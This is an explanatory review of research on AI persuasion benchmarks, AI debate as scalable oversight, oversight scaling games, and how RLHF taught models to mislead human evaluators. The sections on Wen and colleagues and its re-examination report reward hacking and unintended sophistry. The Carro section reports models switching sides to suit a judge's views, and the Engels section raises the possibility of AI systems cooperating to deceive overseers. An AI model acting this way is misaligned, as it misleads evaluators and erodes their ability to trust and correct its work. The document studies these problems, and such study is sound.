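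The tests' rankings are more consistent for the worst models, since most of them put the smallest models near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten other models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. We should expect some drop, because correlations shrink when the models compared have similar abilities, and five models is a very small sample. Still, which frontier model ranks as the most persuasive depends heavily on the test.

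The type of task seemed to matter. Agreement was moderate among the five rational persuasion tests (0.56), but close to zero among the three reliable manipulation tests (0.03) and between the two groups (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all of those three manipulation tests.

The subject may matter as well. Tests on similar topics agreed at 0.52, compared with 0.19 for tests on different topics. If subject explains the gap, that counts against the premise that persuasive skill carries over between subjects. But the type of task could also explain it, because topic and task overlap heavily. All three tests about politics and society, for example, involve rational persuasion. The researchers also tried 18 ways of grouping only eight tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number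 of attempts.

Rankings even changed with the listener's character. In Reduce Meat, the simulated person was sometimes easy to persuade and sometimes hard, and the rankings for these two kinds of listener had a correlation of −0.30. Each ranking rests on only 40 conversations per model, so some of the difference could be chance, but the result is a reason to doubt that success with the easy listeners predicts success with the hard ones.

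### Ability and willingness

All nine tests instruct the model to persuade, and some models refuse. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. A model's score therefore depends on both how well it persuades and how often it refuses.

Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Nearly all of the increase came from excluding attempts by two models on two tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused almost every round of MakeMePay.

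Models can also decline without openly refusing. In False Claim, the model receives a factual question and a false answer, and must write a paragraph supporting that answer. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both open refusals and corrections, models declined between 12% and 84% of the time, and the ones that declined most had the lowest scores.

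The ranking changed completely when Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, and the models that declined most often became the most persuasive. GPT-5.6 Sol got the listener to give the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The False Claim test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

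This one correction has a large effect on the overall result. Seven of the 28 pairs of reliable tests include False Claim, so if the other 21 stay the same, the average correlation becomes roughly

$$0.25 + \frac{7}{28}\,(0.38 + 0.26) \approx 0.41.$$

The researchers didn't measure indirect refusals on the other tests, where such refusals could be obscuring more agreement. However, the 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasive ability. If it complied mainly when the false answer was fairly plausible, it had an easier task than a model that complied every time.

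The argument about evaluators depends mainly on ability, because a model may argue for its own mistaken work without being given a deceptive request it could refuse. A low score on a manipulation test may reflect refusals, so it is weak evidence that a model couldn't mislead an evaluator. Developers can measure ability better by testing models before their final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

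Willingness also depends on how the request is put. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether models tried to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, whether or not they succeeded. Many models often tried to persuade the user on harmful topics such as radicalisation, although they always refused direct requests for help with those topics. One of the six groups of statements concerned weakening human control over AI. Kowal and colleagues point out that obeying an open request to persuade is different from a system slowly building a user's trust to avoid detection, which their test did not cover.

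### General capability

Two persuasion tests could also agree simply because more capable models do better at both. To check, Dementaviciute and colleagues tested every model on knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and on following instructions (IFEval), and combined the results into a capability score. The table shows how closely each persuasion ranking followed this score.

| Test | Correlation with general capability |
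|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 |
| False Claim | −0.57 |

Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the capability score's ranking than to that of any other persuasion test. False Claim ranked them in nearly the reverse order because the more capable models declined its task more often.

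*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of check on AI safety tests and found that scores on many of them closely followed general capability. Some link between persuasion and general capability is to be expected, since a model that wanders off topic won't persuade anyone, as the study of model size and single messages found with human readers.

To see what the persuasion tests share beyond capability, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts. For tests *a* and *b* and capability *C*, the formula is

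$$\rho_{ab\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{aC}\,\rho_{bC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{aC}^2)(1-\rho_{bC}^2)}}.$$

For False Claim and Reduce Meat, which had a correlation of −0.11, this gives

$$\frac{-0.11 - (-0.57)(0.63)}{\sqrt{(1-0.57^2)(1-0.63^2)}} \approx 0.39.$$

So these two tests agree moderately after removing the effect of capability, which had moved their rankings in opposite directions. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so capability accounted for almost all of their agreement. Removing capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. The two short tests used to measure capability can't capture all of it, so some of the remaining 0.15 may reflect capability too.

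This leaves little sign of a persuasive skill separate from general capability. Evaluators in different fields could still begin to fail at about the same time if general progress makes models more persuasive on every subject. But that progress would probably also reduce the number of wrong outputs, so this would be less alarming than if persuasion improved alone.

The argument that persuasion is a general skill looks weaker when persuasion tests are compared with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed the rankings of 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning. Different persuasion tests agree with each other less well than that, but we would expect them to agree at least as well if persuasion were unusually general.

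Refusals may explain much of the gap, because Desai and colleagues also found weak agreement among tests of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are badly made, since a concept like safety may have several distinct parts. Persuasion could also have several parts.

### How often models manipulate

The results resemble those of an earlier study, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), although it measured something different. That study tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. It varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, what reward the model could expect, and how useful manipulation would be.

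When the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation, the average correlation between the models' rankings in different settings was 0.055. This average covers five of the six settings, because the researchers added the sixth later to test their predictions. Correlations for the ten pairs of settings ranged from −0.60 to 0.55, and four were negative. With six models, a correlation must be almost 0.9 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the ten is that large.

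Most of the scores record how often or how far a model misbehaved, and not whether it convinced anyone:

- In a bargaining game, the score was how often the model overstated the value it placed on a resource by more than 10%.
- In a sales conversation, it was the share of false or misleading answers to a buyer who followed a script and could not be persuaded.
- On a committee, it was how much the model favoured one candidate in its private ratings, before any discussion.
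- In a village game, it was how much the model held back from a shared fund.

A very persuasive model that behaved honestly would score low on all four, and a model that lied clumsily could score high. The low correlation is therefore evidence that willingness to manipulate in one setting doesn't predict willingness in another, but it provides little evidence about whether persuasive ability carries over.

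The remaining setting, a debate, partly measured success. The model argued for the false side of a factual question against a Claude model arguing for the truth, while three other models acted as jurors and reported their beliefs before and after. The result depended most on how far the jurors' starting beliefs were from the false side. This distance had about four times as much influence as the reward promised to the model, and eight times as much as the model's instructions about manipulation. This fits the idea that resistance limits what a persuader can do, although Zaman and colleagues did not directly compare resistance with the skill of different models.

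One of their transcripts shows how a false answer can win without invented facts. The jurors had to judge the claim that Missouri repealed its school segregation laws about 22 years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. The study counts this claim as true. GPT-5.5 argued that the ruling had already voided the laws, so removing them from the books in 1976 was a formality, not a real repeal. The Claude model conceded the debate, and one juror's belief in the claim fell from 85% to 5%.

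### From rankings to thresholds

Low agreement between rankings is evidence against a single ranking of models by persuasiveness that holds everywhere. It doesn't show that any model would fail to persuade evaluators in some field, because a correlation only measures how models rank relative to each other, and the argument depends on whether each model passes a threshold.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose evaluators in tax law and chemistry both accept wrong outputs once a model's persuasive force reaches 30.

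| Model | Force in tax law | Force in chemistry, first case | Force in chemistry, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Z | 40 | 60 | 15 |

In the first case, the chemistry ranking is the exact reverse of the tax law ranking (a correlation of −1), but all three models can mislead evaluators in both fields. In the second case, the rankings match perfectly, but no model can mislead the chemists. A high correlation would therefore not have settled whether the argument is right, any more than a low one does.

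Low agreement between the tests' rankings weakens any warning system that relies on a single test. A developer that found its model unpersuasive about politics would have little reason to assume it was also unpersuasive about medicine. Different rankings also make the first model to mislead chemists less likely to be the first to mislead tax lawyers. Whether those two events would be months or years apart depends on how much the models differ in persuasive ability, which rankings don't show.

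A more useful test would keep the task the same and measure how often one model gets evaluators to accept wrong answers in several subjects. Mislead Debate comes closest, because it draws its questions from three collections, which cover general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. The model ranking from each collection correlated with the ranking from all three together at 0.66 to 0.80.

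These figures are weaker evidence that the skill carries over than they appear, because each collection is part of the total. Three unrelated collections of equal weight would each correlate at about 0.58 with their combined score. The observed figures therefore suggest only weak to moderate correlations between the subjects, perhaps 0.15 to 0.45.

The test was also the least reliable of the nine. The researchers limited each message to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which cut some models off mid-argument. When they regenerated answers without the limit, the results were more reliable, but the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

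The simulated listener is another reason for caution. A second listener, from another developer, produced fairly similar rankings on the two tests where the researchers tried it (0.77 and 0.83). But two language models may respond similarly to each other and still differently from people, and Kowal and colleagues note that many researchers dispute whether such models are adequate substitutes for human minds. Also, if the listener is so easily persuaded that nearly all strong persuaders succeed, the tests could hide differences between them.

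This objection carries less weight for some evaluators, because developers also use language models to judge other models' work. The target of persuasion in False Claim was GPT-4.1 mini, a model that might do this job. When the median model complied, a single paragraph of its misleading evidence made GPT-4.1 mini give a false answer 63% of the time.

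## Judges who hear one AI advocate and judges who hear two

In the False Claim test, GPT-4.1 mini read one paragraph of misleading evidence and nothing from the other side. Most evaluators are in a similar position, because the system that produced an output is usually the only one explaining it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy, in which a second AI argues against the first. Debate relies on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If that is true, a judge who hears two equally skilled advocates can often tell which is right, even on a question the judge could not answer alone.

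Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared judges who heard one AI advocate with judges who heard two. More persuasive advocates made judges less accurate when the judges heard only one, but more accurate when they heard two arguing against each other.

### Questions about a story the judge could not read

The questions came from a reading comprehension test on science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Only the AI advocates, not the judges, could read the story. This difference in access represented a future gap in ability between an AI system and the people checking its work.

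In consultancy, one advocate argues for an answer the researchers assigned, and the judge can question the advocate. The answer is right half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers, and each can criticize what the other said in earlier rounds.

Both formats ran for three rounds with the same overall word limit, so judges in debates did not get more to read. Without that limit the comparison would have been unfair, because model judges tended to favour longer arguments, even weaker ones. Advocates could quote the story. Software marked quotations that exactly matched the text as verified, and judges were told to trust only those.

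| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate, right half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing advocates | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | At least 89% | 92.5% |

The figures for human judges who heard advocates come from 953 judgements by 21 people. The researchers had picked them from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their decisions well. GPT-4-Turbo served as both the model judge and the advocates.

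Even a single advocate helped the human judges, although it argued for the wrong answer half the time. But in the American quiz, Claude's help and harm roughly cancelled out. The verified quotations probably explain much of the difference, since quiz takers had no way to check what they read.

Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the advocate. The advocate would quote real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. When questioning turned up nothing, the judge could not tell whether the advocate was honest or hiding evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the missing passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly.

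### Raising persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by judge approval, which is how often a judge picked the answer an advocate argued for. Each advocate argued for both answers, so none gained from being assigned the easier one. As with the feedback Barnes described, nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate this score.

To produce advocates of varying skill, the researchers used several models and selected among candidate arguments, as in the levers study. A model that had not seen the story chose each argument from up to 32 candidates. The researchers also had a model criticise and revise its own arguments, which helped less.

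In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as advocates became more persuasive, because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary chat training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at misleading. In debate, accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness for all three model judges.

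Judges' accuracy in consultancy fell partly because the advocate argues for the wrong answer in half of its cases. If it won every time, its judge would be right exactly 50% of the time. The advocates' improvement wasn't limited to cases where they argued for the truth. If it had been, they could have become more persuasive for a while without making judges less accurate.

The odds from the first section's illustration show how the same skill can have opposite effects. Suppose a judge's own knowledge gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and an advocate's case multiplies the odds for its side by *P*. With one advocate, the odds of a correct verdict are 3*P* when it argues for the right answer and 3/*P* when it argues for the wrong one. With two advocates, they are

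$$3 \times \frac{P_{\text{right}}}{P_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

| Force of each advocate (invented) | One advocate, arguing for the right answer | One advocate, arguing for the wrong answer | Average with one advocate | Two equal advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 97% | 23% | 60% | 75% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 3% | 51% | 75% |

Two equally persuasive advocates leave the judge's view unchanged. Debate helps only if the same model can make a stronger case for the right answer than for the wrong one. If the case for the right answer is always twice as strong, accuracy in this example rises to 86% and stays there however persuasive the model becomes. Accuracy keeps rising with skill only if that ratio also grows. The ratio did grow in the story experiments, but that growth doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

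AI's general persuasive skill could keep rising without evaluators failing in every field at once, provided each evaluator also heard an equally able opponent. Without opponents, the same rise pushes evaluators' accuracy down toward chance.

The evidence for these opposite trends comes from model judges. Khan and colleagues ran the closest test with people, a smaller experiment of 519 judgements that replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker advocates. Both were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo when they argued alone. People were also less accurate after debates between copies of either weaker model than after GPT-4-Turbo's debates, which is some evidence that better debaters help human judges too.

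But weaker models also read stories less well, so the drop may not be due to persuasiveness alone. The two weaker advocates did about equally well with human judges, even though model judges' ratings had put a larger gap between them than between the better one and GPT-4-Turbo. People and models therefore seem to find somewhat different things persuasive.

### Where the honest side gets its advantage

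The model judge's accuracy depended largely on the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the advocates' arguments, the judge became less accurate in both formats, because an advocate could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and kept only the quotations, the judge became more accurate than it had been with both. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side, even when an opponent could answer them.

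More persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. Persuasiveness in this experiment therefore included skill at finding evidence, which is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation. Among the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. They expect other fields to need different kinds of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. How well debate protects judges would then depend on how easily they can verify evidence, which varies between fields, as resistance does. A dispute over the wording of a contract, for example, looks well suited to debate.

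Human judges also had a fair idea of when their verdicts might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Irving and colleagues had hoped that evaluators could recognize which questions they can't judge. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debates than after consultancies.

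### Smaller gains on other tasks

Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial handicap. Evaluators can usually read all of the work but struggle to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and most of the sets put the judge in this more realistic position. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the advocate, and models of equal or lesser ability were the judges.

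| Type of question | Debate compared with one advocate | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a text that only the advocates can read | More accurate | More accurate, except with the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with no hidden text | More accurate | Mixed: more accurate with one judge, no reliable difference with another, less accurate with the weakest and strongest |
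| With images that everyone can see | More accurate | No reliable difference |

Debate therefore beat consultancy for every type of question, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because an advocate that is wrong half the time is a poor source of help. Comparing debate with judges working alone is a harder test, and debate made little or no difference to accuracy when the judge could already see everything relevant. On questions about a hidden text, every judge did best when the researchers let it read the text.

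Persuasiveness also mattered less than it had in the story experiments. Kenton and colleagues measured the persuasiveness of five versions of a debater by how often each won. On questions about hidden texts, more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On questions without a hidden text, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in how accurate the verdicts were.

All five debaters won more often with the right answer than with the wrong one, with or without a hidden text. That supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these models. But on questions without a hidden text, the honest side's advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. In terms of the odds above, the ratio was greater than 1 and stayed roughly level. Making both debaters more persuasive would then neither help nor harm judges much on those questions.

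An analysis of 24 failed debates helps explain why judges reached the wrong verdict. In a set of logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts came from the judge's own errors in logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not make use of the point. An easily refuted lie can still succeed if the judge can't follow the refutation. In a set of questions about common misconceptions, 6 of the 12 failures involved ambiguous wording that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

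Debate would probably not protect evaluators equally in every field, because it can fail in two largely unrelated ways. It would fail in technical fields when the evaluator can't follow one advocate's correction of the other, and in fields with loosely worded questions when each advocate can defend its own reading.

### When the system chooses its own side

In practice, an AI system argues for the answer it has produced, which is usually right, rather than being assigned a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at cases in which Gemini was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. Those answers were right 88% of the time on questions about hidden texts, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

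Judges who heard a single advocate were about as convinced when Gemini's choice was wrong as when it was right. Such a judge can look accurate while barely telling right choices from wrong ones, because agreeing every time would score 88% on the first of those sets. When a second advocate argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

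An invented example shows what that trade costs. Out of 100 outputs, 88 are right and 12 are wrong.

| | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Correct verdicts out of 100 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 90% | 90% | 80 | 11 |
| Two advocates | 80% | 50% | 76 | 6 |

Judges who hear two advocates make fewer correct decisions overall than judges who hear one, but they let through barely half as many wrong outputs. Two advocates are therefore better when a false positive could do serious damage, but not when the main harm is having to redo work that was fine. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose one advocate and let more errors through. Kenton and colleagues were interested in the one-advocate case because training a model on those judges' verdicts could reinforce its mistakes.

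### Arguing for and against a model's own opinion

A debater that argues for a wrong answer may believe it rather than be lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated what a model argues from what it seems to believe. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

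All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion, whether or not they had an opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but two of their other results count against it.

Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's opinion and let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, which they rarely did without the description. A system that did this with a real evaluator would argue for whatever the evaluator already believed, and the advantage of sincerity would not protect the evaluator.

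The researchers also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's opinion and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, which is odd because those arguments lost more debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort, at least in people, and so produces more elaborate arguments.

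A simpler explanation is that the models won more often when arguing for their own opinions because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already shared many of them. Some of the questions, such as whether a student should look up answers online during an exam, have an answer that most people would accept. When debates on a question were repeated, the judge also chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. This suggests that it often had a view of its own. The questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincerity led the judge toward the truth.

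### Evidence from human judges

Results with human judges have depended on how good the debaters were. Kenton and colleagues recount that early debates between people, which lasted one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on the same kind of reading questions. Later, longer debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues then found a clear benefit when GPT-4-Turbo debated with selected arguments. These results fit their claim that debate needs persuasive debaters, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

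In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied public controversies rather than stories. According to Carro and colleagues, Rahman's team tested whether debate can guide biased judges toward the truth about COVID-19 and climate change, using people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Such judges are useful for testing belief bias because they start with strong views, unlike readers of an unseen story.

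The experiments by Khan and by Kenton used models from 2023 and 2024, and later systems are far more persuasive. Because only the two sides' relative persuasiveness counts in a debate, whether the honest side's advantage has grown or shrunk since then matters more to evaluators than how persuasive the newer systems are overall.

In the experiments, one of the two answers is also always right and somebody always argues for it, but an evaluator can't count on either condition. Two copies of a model that share a misconception might both favour the same wrong answer if they could choose. An opponent can also give up, as the Claude model did in the debate about Missouri's segregation laws. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that more capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

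### Oversight success in four games

Engels and colleagues asked how the success of oversight changes as the overseer and the system it oversees become more capable. They treated oversight as a game between the two, had up to 14 language models play both roles in four games, and fitted a curve to each game's results.

They scored the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

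$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An opponent rated 200 points higher wins about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins ten games for every one it loses, or about 91% of the time.

Each model received separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in every game. The researchers compared these with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' replies. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like to read, which makes them an imperfect measure of ability.

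The expected curve has a flat stretch, a slope and another flat stretch. If *g* is general ability, a model's rating at a particular game is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below *g*₁, the model is too weak to play sensibly, and slightly more ability doesn't help. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points at the game. Above *g*₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, like an adult at noughts and crosses. The researchers saw all three ranges in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. For the oversight games, they included a flat range only where the data supported one.

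| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a dishonest player in a group | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Finding a deliberate fault in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a role-played scenario | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

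The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so Debate's higher figure does not by itself show that it is far safer.

The percentages are also estimates for a chain of oversight, not results of single games. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers the 400 points. Every link must succeed, so four links that each succeed 80% of the time would give only 41% overall. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of links with the best estimated result. The strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data.

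The line for debaters is roughly flat, as we would expect if their persuasive force cancels out. The researchers ran debates on four sets of only 20 questions each. More capable judges did better on three of the sets, but their ratings hardly changed on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

### What different curves imply for a single threshold

These curves are hard to reconcile with one level of general ability at which evaluators fail everywhere. Suppose an evaluator's rating stays at *G* while AI systems improve. The evaluator starts to lose more often than not when *E*(*g*) passes *G*, which on the sloping stretch happens at

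$$g^{*} = g_1 + \frac{G - E_1}{\alpha}.$$

If *G* is 200 points above *E*₁, a field where *α* is 1 reaches its threshold after 200 points of progress beyond *g*₁, and a field where *α* is 0.25 reaches it after 800. If the upper flat stretch lies below *G*, the field never reaches its threshold, however capable the systems become. Fields would fail together only if their slopes, starting points and evaluators happened to match, or if general ability rose so fast that the differences hardly mattered.

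The four games, however, differ in task as well as subject, and only some of them depend on persuasion. In the programming game, more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but no better at getting a working fault past the overseer, so the steep line for that game reflects programming skill more than skill at deceiving a reviewer. The study is therefore better evidence that oversight fails at different levels of ability for different tasks than it is evidence that persuasive skill fails to carry over between subjects.

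All of the overseers were language models. A developer can replace a model overseer with a more capable one, so it is good news when overseers' ratings rise with capability, but human evaluators don't improve with each new release, and for them the opponent's rating matters most. That rating stayed roughly flat as capability increased in debate and in the role-played scenario, and rose in the other two games. People might start from a higher rating than these overseers did, since human judges beat model judges in every format that Khan and colleagues tested, but Engels and colleagues did not measure where a person would fall on any of the four scales.

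## Models trained on human approval in reading and programming

A model can become better at getting people to accept incorrect work without anyone asking it to, because a common way of training chatbots rewards human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

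A little algebra shows how this could reward being convincing over being right. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers are right, and evaluators accept right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Training can raise approval by making more answers right or by getting evaluators to approve more of the wrong ones. If half the answers are right, and evaluators approve 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises overall approval by only 0.1 points. Raising the approval rate for wrong answers by one point raises overall approval by 0.5 points. The worse evaluators are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less training rewards accuracy.

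### Evaluators' errors before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with people in two fields. They released the paper in 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

The reading questions came from the collection that Khan and colleagues used for their debates. A model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Unlike Khan's judges, the evaluators could read the passage, but they had only three minutes, enough to read about 750 words of a 5,000-word story at an ordinary 250 words a minute. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem, and evaluators had about ten minutes to read it and run it on their own test cases.

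The 35 reading evaluators were teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programming evaluators were mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had dropped people who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever argument the model produced. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with the known answers.

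| Task | What earned reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Rise (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A high score from a reward model trained on reading questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading | A high score from a reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for the problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

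After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading and 18.3 in programming, which the paper's abstract gives as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both fields. With the first reward for reading, 58.5% of evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance.

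Training multiplied the odds that evaluators would accept a wrong output by about 2.7 with either reading reward and by 2.2 in programming. Before training, evaluators accepted fewer wrong outputs in programming than in reading, as we would expect, because they could run the programs. But being able to run the programs did not prevent a similar rise in the odds after training.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which means the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

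In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

In reading, the trained model argued for wrong answers more coherently and made better use of invented or selectively chosen evidence. In programming, its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

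Wen and colleagues called the effect unintended sophistry because nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made their models more persuasive on political issues. Wen and colleagues also described their training as a standard procedure. If that is right, developers who use human feedback could be causing the same problem without noticing it.

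### The re-examination of the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted in December 2025 and later published in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

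They had planned to build on the original experiment, but became suspicious when their reproduction produced a model that chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. They then read the code and found two serious faults in the reading task.

The first fault was that the reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the story. Such a model can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so *t* and *f* in the formula above are nearly equal, and accuracy barely raises the reward. The model can still give higher scores to arguments that sound plausible.

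The second fault was that during training, the model saw only the first few hundred words of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 87% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and could earn more reward only by defending its guesses better.

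The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-follow programs. In the version posted in December 2025, the researchers wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming effect.

### What Chandna and colleagues reran

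Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. They gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (which can take in much longer texts), and had the model reason before it answered. They also ran a version with Llama 3.1 and reasoning but with the original restrictions on the stories.

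| Version of the training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reward rose while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% | Yes |
| Newer model, reasoning first, full stories | 49% | 72% | No |
| Newer model, reasoning first, original restrictions | Not stated | Near chance | No |

When the reward model could read the full stories, the result reversed, and training for approval made the language model much more accurate. In the formula, being able to check an answer against the story widens the gap between *t* and *f*, so the language model is rewarded for being right.

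Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking (a rising score without the improvement it is meant to measure) entirely to the missing parts of the stories. Their third version is evidence against this, because the hacking disappeared even though those parts were still missing. Either the newer model or the reasoning must have helped eliminate it, but they lacked the computing budget to find out which.

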